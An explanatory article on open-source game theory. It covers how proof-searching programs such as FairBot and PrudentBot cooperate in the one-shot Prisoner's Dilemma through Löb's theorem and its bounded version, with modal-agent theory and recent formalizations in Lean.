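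Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software that calculates how such agents act against each other, and used it to check the paper's results. According to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, Duclaux and colleagues more recently formalized this kind of game theory in the proof checker Lean, with software that generates the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

### Why the result is not mutual defection

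Mutual defection looks just as consistent with the two programs' rules, since both would defect if there were no proof that either cooperates. One might expect a similar argument, with defection in place of cooperation, to prove that they defect instead.

The mirror-image argument for defection fails at step 1, where PA would have to prove that if there is a proof that FairBot₁ defects, then FairBot₂ defects. FairBot₂ defects only if there is *no* proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. A proof that FairBot₁ defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves both. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), so it cannot prove this step. Patrick LaVictoire gave the same explanation in a 2013 post on the discussion site LessWrong, also called *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.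 He wrote that a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, and that nothing similar holds for defection.

The outcome thus depends on what the programs search for. Consider a program that cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If two such programs meet, the five steps go through with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so by Löb's theorem both defect, even though each sounds more generous than FairBot. Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot is written to search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

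### From LessWrong to the 2013 workshop

The proof that FairBot cooperates with itself came from Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich who posted on LessWrong. His early post *AI cooperation in practice* described two programs that each search for a proof that both will give the same output, and cooperate if they find one. He meant this to formalize Yudkowsky's proposed strategy of cooperating exactly when you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Slepnev wrote that people had known how to make this work only for programs with identical code, but that an AI built by humans and one built by extraterrestrials might be very different. He offered a tentative proof based on Löb's theorem and warned that he had been studying the subject for only four days.

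Neither Slepnev nor LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, knew that economists and computer scientists had already published the method based on identical code. Both had searched the literature with the wrong keywords. When Slepnev found the papers by accident, he reported them in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia* and admitted to "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia". As far as he knew, the use of Löb's theorem was still new. He wrote it up in an unpublished draft, and the 2014 paper reproduces his proof with his permission.

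LaVictoire came to the problem from decision theory for a single agent. According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history based on interviews with many of the contributors, he was trying to formalize timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for Newcomblike problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. His first version of the agent later named Masquerade failed because of Löb's theorem. In September 2012 he fixed this by letting the agent move between formal systems of different strength, but a month later he found that it failed his own test of optimality.

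He presented Masquerade at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and participants' changes to it led to the general idea of a modal agent. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's behavior. LaVictoire posted a draft with the results on LessWrong that June, and the full paper followed in January 2014.

This history helps explain why an institute concerned with one dominant AI produced a theorem about two programs. MIRI quoted LaVictoire as saying the work was significant because such games are a "toy universe" for studying advanced decision theory, in which superrationality actually works. He also took them as a hint that good communication can make cooperation possible without the usual burden of enforcement and punishment. This second idea is much closer to the concerns of cooperative AI.

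### What FairBot guarantees and what it gives up

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. If everything PA proves is true, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot never gets the payoff of 0 and is unexploitable. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that two FairBots therefore also form a program equilibrium. A player facing FairBot gets 2 if FairBot cooperates, since that player's program must then be cooperating too, and at most 1 if FairBot defects, so no replacement program can earn more than the 2 that a FairBot already gets.

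The guarantee assumes that PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. Levine assumes only that PA is right about the outputs of the programs in the game. Few mathematicians doubt this, but the guarantee does depend on it, and consistency alone would not be enough. Suppose FairBot used a different formal system, made up of PA and the false axiom that PA contains a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, this system is consistent if PA is. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if PA contains a contradiction and defects otherwise. The opponent will defect, but the new system proves that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

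FairBot also relies on the opponent running the code it has shown. Barasz and colleagues named the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setting, followed by the enormous computations that even the versions with limited proof searches might need. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

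Within the model, FairBot does better than CliqueBot against rewritten copies but worse against a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues call CooperateBot. PA easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates and gets 2. Defecting would have earned it 3, because CooperateBot cooperates regardless. The table gives the payoffs of CliqueBot and FairBot against several opponents.

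| Opponent | CliqueBot gets | FairBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of itself | 2 | 2 |
| A copy with an added comment | 1 | 2 |
| A program that always defects | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2 |
| The other program in this table | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that FairBot does not cooperate with every agent that cooperates with its own copies. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's code differs from its own, and FairBot defects because there is no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues were more concerned about the payoff point FairBot gives up by cooperating with CooperateBot, and designed PrudentBot to gain that point while still cooperating with FairBot.

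## PrudentBot and the theory of modal agents

PrudentBot is FairBot with a second test added. It cooperates with an opponent X only if

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with one more axiom, which states that PA is consistent. If either proof is missing, PrudentBot defects.

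The first test is the same as FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The second screens out opponents that would cooperate with anyone. CooperateBot fails it because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. DefectBot passes the second test but fails the first. FairBot and copies of PrudentBot pass both.

A program with all these properties was hard to find. LaVictoire wrote that his earlier agent, Masquerade, came close but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after Barasz and Herreshoff wrote their software for calculating matches.

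### Why the second test needs PA+1

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. PA would have to prove that there is no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Proving that no such proof exists therefore amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do but PA+1 can. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, likewise explain the choice of PA+1 by pointing out that when the opponent itself searches for proofs, the test has to establish that a search in PA fails.

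If the second test ran in PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copy. Both defect against DefectBot only because a search in PA fails, and PA cannot prove that such a search fails. Moving both tests up to PA+1 does not help, since proving that a search in PA+1 fails takes PA+2 (PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent). The second test therefore has to run in a stronger system than the first. Barasz and colleagues note that a much stronger system would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

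### Modal agents and rank

FairBot (FB) and PrudentBot (PB) can both be written as short formulas, in which X(Z) means "X cooperates with Z" and DB is DefectBot.

- FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB)
- PB(Z) ↔ □Z(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DB))

The last part of PrudentBot's formula reads "PA proves that if PA is consistent, then Z defects against DefectBot". This is true exactly when PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

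Barasz and colleagues define a *modal agent* by a formula of this kind. The formula may mention how the opponent acts towards the agent and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but only inside boxes. *Rank* makes "simpler" precise. A rank-0 agent uses no other agents, and an agent of rank k uses only agents of lower rank, so two agents can never be defined in terms of each other. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it uses DefectBot. (Arbital's *Modal combat* uses the word differently, for the largest number of boxes nested inside one another.)

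A match between two modal agents gives a pair of equations. For two FairBots, the equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, where a and b are the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate. In ordinary logic, circular equations can have several solutions or none. For example, p ↔ p holds whether p is true or false, and p ↔ ¬p has no solution. An earlier approach to program equilibrium, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, had this problem in many interesting matches. The boxes in the modal agents' equations prevent it by guaranteeing exactly one solution.

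*Fixed-point theorem.* Suppose p appears in the formula φ(p) only inside boxes. Then there is a formula ψ, which does not contain p, such that ψ ↔ φ(ψ) is provable. Any two formulas with this property are provably equivalent.

For p ↔ □p the solution is ⊤, the statement that is always true. This is Löb's theorem again, and it is why FairBot cooperates with its copy. For p ↔ ¬□p, which amounts to "I am not provable", the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. The fixed-point theorem behind these solutions belongs to *provability logic*, the logic of the box, and was known long before anyone applied it to games. Barasz and colleagues used it to show that every match between modal agents has exactly one outcome, which depends only on the two agents' formulas.

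They also proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents act alike towards everyone. CliqueBot does not do this, so it is not a modal agent. Suppose someone adds a comment to CliqueBot but doesn't change the stored text it compares opponents with. The new program acts as CliqueBot does towards every opponent, yet CliqueBot defects against it because the code differs.

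### Calculating a match world by world

*A primer on provability logic*, a post on the researchers' forum, notes that a computer can always decide whether a formula is provable in this logic. In the worst case the calculation is very slow, but the formulas for these agents are short enough to work out by hand.

The box can be interpreted using a series of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every statement is either true or false in each world. "And", "not" and "if" have their usual meanings within a world, and □A is true in a world exactly when A is true in all lower-numbered worlds.

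World 0 has no lower worlds, so every statement that begins with a box is true there, including □⊥. In every other world □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false in world 0. So PA is inconsistent in world 0. In world 1 PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, in world 2 PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. If PA proves only true statements, all these systems are consistent, so none of the numbered worlds is the real one. Higher-numbered worlds match reality more closely, and an agent's actual action is the one the sequence settles on.

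It always settles, because □A can change only once, from true to false, just after the first world in which A fails, and an agent's formula combines a finite number of boxes. A match also has only one outcome, because under this rule what happens in each world depends entirely on the worlds below it, so one can fill them in from the bottom without making any choices.

PA proves a statement about a match if it is true in every world, PA+1 if it is true from world 1 upwards, and PA+2 if it is true from world 2 upwards. PrudentBot's first test therefore covers all lower worlds, and its second test covers all of them except world 0.

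The second test depends on how each opponent acts against DefectBot, so that comes first.

- FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in world 0, where every box is true. From world 1 on it defects, because DefectBot defected in world 0. The sequence is C, D, D, D.
- PrudentBot's first test gives the same sequence, and DefectBot always passes the second test, so the sequence is again C, D, D, D.
- CooperateBot cooperates in every world.

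The table shows what PrudentBot does in its own matches.

| PrudentBot's opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Settles on | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | C | C | C | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C | 2 |
| DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D | 1 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D | 3 |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only in world 0, which the second test excludes, so FairBot passes that test in every world. Whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot therefore depends only on the first test. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other in world 0, so they also do in world 1, and likewise in every world after that. By the same reasoning, two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

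DefectBot passes the first test only in world 0, which has no lower worlds to check. CooperateBot passes the first test in every world. It also passes the second test in world 1, because the only lower world is world 0, which that test skips. In world 2 the second test covers world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot in world 2 and all higher worlds.

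If the second test ran in PA instead, world 0 would count in the calculation. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot in that world, so both would fail the test from world 1 on.

In 2026 A. M. Berns formalized modal agents in the proof checker Lean, as part of the library *Formalized Agent Foundations*. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to their own. Berns kept the 2014 idealization that an agent finds any proof that exists, however long, so the formalization does not represent proof lengths or run the programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, another project from the same year, covers nine programs with limited proof searches. Barasz and Herreshoff's software calculates one match at a time, whereas a proof checker can also verify theorems about all modal agents.

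### Why PrudentBot has to consider DefectBot

PrudentBot checks how its opponent would treat a third program. Modal agents without such a check have rank 0, and Barasz and colleagues proved that none of them both achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. A modal agent therefore needs this seemingly clumsy check to do both.

The proof is short. Let X be a rank-0 agent with formula φ, so that X cooperates with Z exactly when φ(Z(X)) is true.

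1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CooperateBot) is equivalent to φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. So X(FairBot) is equivalent to φ(□X(FairBot)).
3. If the two cooperate with each other, FairBot has found a proof of X(FairBot). PA can then also prove □X(FairBot), so PA proves that □X(FairBot) is equivalent to ⊤.
4. Replacing □X(FairBot) by ⊤ in step 2 shows that X(FairBot) is equivalent to φ(⊤), and therefore to X(CooperateBot).
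5. Since X cooperates with FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

An agent X that considers only its own match can't tell the two opponents apart, because both provably cooperate with it. Unlike the other opponent, FairBot would have defected if X had, but X can find this out only by examining another match.

The theorem needs the word "mutual". A rank-0 agent that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate defects against CooperateBot, and the world-by-world calculation shows that it cooperates with FairBot. But FairBot defects against it, so the agent gets 0.

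*Yet More Modal Combat*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that uses a weak and a strong proof system and bases its choice only on the match it is in. It defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copies, but with only some versions of FairBot. Another post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself must be equivalent to FairBot. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 seems to be a counterexample. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but it cooperates with an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. The ordinary FairBot defects against that opponent because PA cannot prove that the opponent will cooperate.

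### Three obstacles to a best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against the other opponents in the table. But no program can be the best of all programs, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Modal agents cannot inspect an opponent's code for its name, so there was some hope of finding a best agent among them, but Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles.

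TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *DefectBot*. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets a payoff of 2, and defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1. More generally, for any two modal agents that do not act identically towards all modal agents, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other against every opponent.

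Under a weaker standard, an agent isn't blamed for being punished, and the best agent is the one that responds correctly to each opponent it meets. No modal agent can meet this standard, because none can respond correctly to JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. The best response is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which earns 3. A program that recognizes FairBot's code can do this easily. A modal agent can't, because JustBot acts exactly as FairBot does towards everyone, and modal agents treat such opponents alike. PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot and gets 2.

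WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each whole number K. It always defects in worlds 0 to K. In each later world, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated in every world from K up to the one before. WaitFairBot therefore returns cooperation, but only a sufficiently strong formal system can prove this. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with the K = 0 version but not the K = 1 version.

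Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it was too long, but the numbered worlds show the idea. Suppose agent X has settled on defecting against DefectBot by world n, and K is at least n. Up to world K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does, so X also defects against WaitFairBot by world K. WaitFairBot therefore keeps defecting from world K+1 onward. Only an agent that cooperates with DefectBot, and so gets 0 against it, can achieve mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot.

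These results make it hard to define "best", but they do not rule out a useful definition, and Barasz and colleagues left this as an open problem. They suggested that allowing formulas to refer to all agents at once might remove some of the obstacles. Informally, they thought PrudentBot was good enough against the opponents one might expect it to meet, since nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally.

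### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot improves on FairBot only if defecting against CooperateBot is right. To many people, this defection looks like a vice because CooperateBot seems trusting. Barasz and colleagues thought this reaction came from treating programs like people, and offered a deliberately silly example.

Suppose someone has a cold and would prefer to stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus also has a "choice". It could mutate and make him so ill that he had to go to the hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak. Viruses very rarely do this. With suitable payoffs, the patient is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody thinks he should cooperate in return by going out and infecting his friends.

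Anything that does not predict an agent's choice can be described as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, because the world does not come divided into agents and everything else. A program that rewards all CooperateBots would therefore give things up for no return. LaVictoire's example was that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

The argument's proponents acknowledged two limits. If a virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, it might make sense to negotiate with it. And if the patient cared about the virus as much as about his friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the discomfort about exploiting CooperateBot probably comes from this kind of concern, since people usually care somewhat about a person who trusts them. The payoffs should already include that concern. If they do,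 and defecting still yields 3 rather than 2, sympathy is not a further reason to cooperate.

A comment under LaVictoire's post raised a better objection, which does not depend on sympathy. It describes a series of opponents, starting with CooperateBot at level 0. The opponent at each higher level simulates how the other player acts against the level below and copies that action. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, PrudentBot defects in return, and the same happens at every higher level. FairBot cooperates at level 0 and therefore at every level.

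| Opponent | PrudentBot gets | FairBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (CooperateBot) | 3 | 2 |
| Level 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Level 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Every higher level | 1 | 2 |

PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot at level 0 and one point less at every higher level. If levels 0 to 2 are equally likely, PrudentBot averages about 1.67 points and FairBot averages 2.

Like TrollBot, these opponents respond to how a player treats another program. But they are much harder to dismiss as unnatural, because a program that predicts others by simulating them has to stop somewhere, and cooperating at the last step is an obvious way to do it. The objection shows that when others can read a program's code, how it treats exploitable programs can affect how more capable opponents treat it. Defection is still the best reply to CooperateBot itself.

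PrudentBot has an advantage in populations of programs, however. CooperateBot and FairBot both get 2 against FairBot, so CooperateBots could become common by chance in a population of FairBots, and DefectBots could then thrive by exploiting them. PrudentBots hold CooperateBots back by defecting against them, so that CooperateBots get 0. This protection may not last, because FairBots do just as well as PrudentBots in a population made up of the two and could gradually replace them. Whether PrudentBot or FairBot is the better program to submit therefore cannot be determined from the theorems alone, since it depends on which opponents are common.

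### Other games

The 2014 paper considered only the Prisoner's Dilemma. A later forum post, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, extended the definition to any game with finitely many players and actions, and the results were mixed.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Without programs, the equilibrium is for both to choose at random. If the players submit modal agents, there is no equilibrium, even if they pick their agents at random, because a modal agent's behavior eventually settles. Against any finite collection of opponents, a player can submit an agent that, in each world, makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move in the world below. This agent wins once the opponent settles. To count as a modal agent, it has to stop updating at some world, but the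 player can choose one late enough for the whole collection. A player who picks a modal agent at random will almost always pick from some finite collection, so the other player can find a reply that wins with probability as close to 1 as they like. This is true for both players, and they can't both win almost all the time, so there is no equilibrium. Letting the agents themselves randomize restores the usual one.

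Reading code does not solve the problem of shifting alliances either. In one example, three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins. If at least two proposals agree, that division takes effect. Otherwise, the coins go overboard. Whatever division the pirates plan, some pair could do better by splitting the third pirate's share. This remains true when modal agents make the proposals.

The post's most curious result concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets so much that taking turns at being exploited is better than cooperating. If a lone defector got 10 and two cooperators got 2 each, for example, two players who exploited each other equally often would average 5. They must agree, without communicating, on who exploits whom. Modal agents can do this because only the action an agent settles on counts, which leaves its moves in the early worlds free to serve as a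 code. One player picks an agent at random, and that agent's early moves encode the chosen outcome. The other player's agent reads the code and plays its side of that outcome. In the post's variant of the game, some equilibrium achieves the best possible average, but only if the players choose among agents of unlimited rank. The post's conclusion was that it was hard to know what to make of this. A reply praised the work but called modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with studying decisions through logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

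Barasz and colleagues had already listed several of these difficulties as open problems, including games with more than two players and games with several good outcomes for the players to bargain over. Besides their "no, not yet" about rational agents, they saw no direct implications of their Prisoner's Dilemma results for people, whose ability to read each other is nothing like access to source code. They thought governments and corporations might be closer to their agents, but that applying the results to them would still not be straightforward. They took the theorems to show that a better decision theory was possible, not that it was practical. Researchers soon used the same logic to study decisions by a single agent, with formulas describing what would follow from each of its possible actions.

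## Cooperation when proof search is limited

The idealized FairBot searches for proofs without limit, so a version that can run needs a maximum proof length, k. FairBotₖ checks every proof of up to k symbols. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

The budget k is part of FairBotₖ's program, so raising it from a thousand to a million produces a different program. Proving that two copies of the new program cooperate requires a new proof, which may be longer. Measuring the proof for one budget and setting k above its length therefore may not work. If the shortest proof were always longer than the budget, two copies of FairBotₖ would defect for every k. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that a proof exists without limiting its length.

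Andrew Critch (2016), a mathematician then at MIRI, settled the question with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The result was published in a journal in 2019. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his website, he wrote that people he knew had expected such a result, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. This made him a little suspicious, since a claim is sometimes hard to write up because it is false.

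### The bounded Löb theorem

Let □ₖA be the statement that A has a proof of at most k symbols, and let A(k) be a statement that mentions the number k. The simplest form of the theorem is as follows.

*Bounded Löb theorem.* Suppose PA proves that □ₖA(k) → A(k) for every k above some number. Then for every sufficiently large k, PA proves A(k) in at most k symbols.

For FairBot, A(k) is the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself. If that statement has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this from FairBotₖ's code, so the theorem applies, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

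The theorem also requires a formal system that can describe any computation and write numbers compactly, so that k takes up about log k symbols, as in decimal notation, rather than k strokes. The system must also be able to check its own proofs efficiently. If A has a proof of n symbols, there must be a proof, not vastly longer than n symbols, that A has such a proof.

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem, but every provability box has a limit on proof length. It uses a smaller limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k, such as a high root of k. Let L(k) be a self-referential sentence equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then A(k)".

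1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then PA can also prove that this proof exists. Combining the two gives a proof of A(k), and because g(k) is so small, everything fits into k symbols.
2. By assumption, A(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. So PA proves, for all large k, that if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then A(k). But that is L(k) itself.
3. Step 2 is a single proof that covers all large k, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular k means writing that number into it, which adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k the total is below g(k).
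4. L(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. PA can verify this too, and step 2 then gives A(k).

Step 3 ensures that the proof does not always exceed the budget. When k rises from a million to a billion, the budget grows a thousandfold, but writing k takes only three more digits.

Critch extended the result to programs that differ in code and in budget. A program with a small fixed budget k may be unable even to write down a much larger opponent's code, so he considered programs whose budget is k plus an allowance, set by a function G, that grows with the length of the opponent's code. He called such a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever there is a proof within its budget that the opponent will cooperate. Two G-fair programs cooperate if G grows fast enough and both values of k are large enough.

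### How large the budget must be

Nobody knows how large k must be for two FairBots to cooperate. The threshold depends on the formal system and on how it encodes programs. Even a much simpler fact, such as that DefectBot defects, takes some space to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that ten characters are too few for this proof, while a billion (about 200,000 pages) should be enough in any reasonable proof language.

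Levine posed an open problem for mathematicians: given a proof of the assumption in Löb's theorem, how much longer can the shortest proof of the conclusion be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would make it possible to calculate a sufficient search limit. He also suggested starting more modestly, by running limited proof searches in a weak formal system and recording the smallest limit k at which two given programs cooperate.

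Levine asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit a long list of open problems that another model had written overnight. While checking this problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof of the published theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. This is the background to Levine's advice to establish "internal domination" and then use "the repaired cooperation argument" to find an explicit threshold.

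He doesn't spell out the repair, but the phrase suggests what was missing. The general theorem allows budgets f(k) other than k, provided that f eventually outgrows, or dominates, the cost of checking certain short proofs. Much of the argument takes place inside the formal system, so the system probably must also be able to prove that f does this, and a given system cannot prove how fast some functions grow. The result about FairBots does not depend on such functions, because their budget is k. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that case in full for a specific formal system.

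Their proof shows that a threshold exists but doesn't compute it, and a threshold extracted from the proof would probably be enormous. They showed that the cost of checking a proof of n symbols grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. As a rough illustration, suppose the cost were exactly n¹⁶ and the proofs to be checked had only log₂ k symbols. Then k would have to exceed (log₂ k)¹⁶. Except for budgets too small to be useful, this happens only when k is above about 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be far lower, since 16 is only an upper bound.

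Even a small budget is too much for a search that tries every string in turn, because an alphabet of 30 characters gives more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of length 100. Critch and colleagues replied that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second, and proof software already uses rules of thumb to search in a sensible order. The order does not help when there is no proof to find, because FairBotₖ has to rule out every proof within its budget before defecting.

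### Why two CUPODs defect

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image, CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

DUPOC, like FairBot, is unexploitable. For the same reason, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. But CUPOD can be exploited. With a proof budget of ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because it finds no proof of defection that short.

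With unlimited proof searches, two CUPODs defect against each other by Löb's theorem, even though they cooperate by default. The bounded version of the theorem extends this result to real programs. A proof of at most k symbols that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect, so for every sufficiently large k such a proof exists, and both programs find it and defect.

The same argument makes two DUPOCs cooperate. When k is very small, no search finds a proof and each program falls back on its default. This reverses both results, so two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect.

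Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DUPOCs would do and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% wrongly predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect. The most common reason was that a proof would have to show that the program finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on without end. The self-referential sentence L(k) avoids this regress.

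The result also holds when cooperation is not certain. A probabilistic DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. At q = 0.9, that is at least 0.8, or 0.81 with independent choices.

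Critch and colleagues argued that two companies or other institutions may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they reveal their inner workings to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and both will defect. The paper therefore recommended that institutions adopt the DUPOC rule, cooperating once they know that the other side will, before revealing their inner workings. The theorem supports this only by analogy, because it assumes reasoners that can represent their own chains of reasoning and the resources needed to produce them, and it does not address how an organization forms its expectations.

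### DUPOC against CUPOD

The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD was harder to work out. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which gives DUPOC 3 and CUPOD 0. The obvious argument is that mirror-image programs must take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable.

But the symmetry between cooperation and defection is imperfect, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not swap them in the formal system that checks the proofs. If that system encodes the two actions differently, a statement about cooperation may have a proof within the search limit while the matching statement about defection does not.

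Duclaux and colleagues repaired the argument in November 2026 by building a system in which the exchange works exactly. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. A proof's length is the number of symbols in it. They also named programs so that exchanging the two action symbols turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

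1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives a proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length. So a search for a statement succeeds exactly when a search for the exchanged statement with the same budget does.
2. If two programs are both replaced by their mirror images, each action in their match therefore changes to the opposite one. DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images, so replacing both only makes them trade places. Their actions must be opposite.
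3. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Hence DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k. CUPOD finds no proof that DUPOC defects, and DUPOC finds no proof that CUPOD cooperates, although both statements are true. The result applies to this particular system, and the original objection still stands in a system that treats the two actions differently.

### A program that always defects

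Two more programs search for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection.

CIMCIC is unexploitable because it cooperates only when it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's. Critch and colleagues used the bounded Löb theorem to show that it cooperates with its copies and with DUPOC when k is large. They also posed the match between DIMCID and CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

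Duclaux and colleagues showed that this answer is wrong for large k, because DIMCID then defects against every program. In PA, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore needs only a few more symbols to become a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", whatever the opponent does. DIMCID would find that longer proof and defect. This meets the condition of Löb's theorem, which implies that a proof of DIMCID's defection exists.

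CIMCIC avoids this outcome because a proof that it defects would lead it to cooperate, so if the proof system is sound, no such proof exists within its search budget. The conditional in PA is not a claim about what would happen if DIMCID cooperated. Reading it that way makes the exercise seem easy, since CooperateBot would obviously still cooperate.

### Failed searches and undecided matches

The bounded Löb theorem deals with searches that succeed. Some matches depend instead on whether a program can prove that another program's search fails.

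Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DUPOC, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k symbols found nothing.

PA can't always prove within the budget that a program's proof search fails. Consider a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be false, so it finds none and defects. If PA could prove within the budget that this search fails, a slightly longer proof would show that the program defects, but that is the kind of proof the program searched for and did not find.

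Logicians do not know how much longer than k symbols a proof of failure may need to be. For any fixed n, PA can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that PA's proof of this needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether about n symbols are enough. Showing that DUPOC's proof fits its budget would answer this question, because it would imply that about n symbols are enough.

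They studied 12 programs, which form 78 pairs when each program is also paired with a copy of itself, and determined the outcome for 69 of the pairs. The other nine outcomes depend on whether a proof of failure fits within the budget. For example, when DUPOC plays CupodTrollBot, DUPOC cooperates and gets 2 if the proof fits, and defects and gets 3 if it doesn't.

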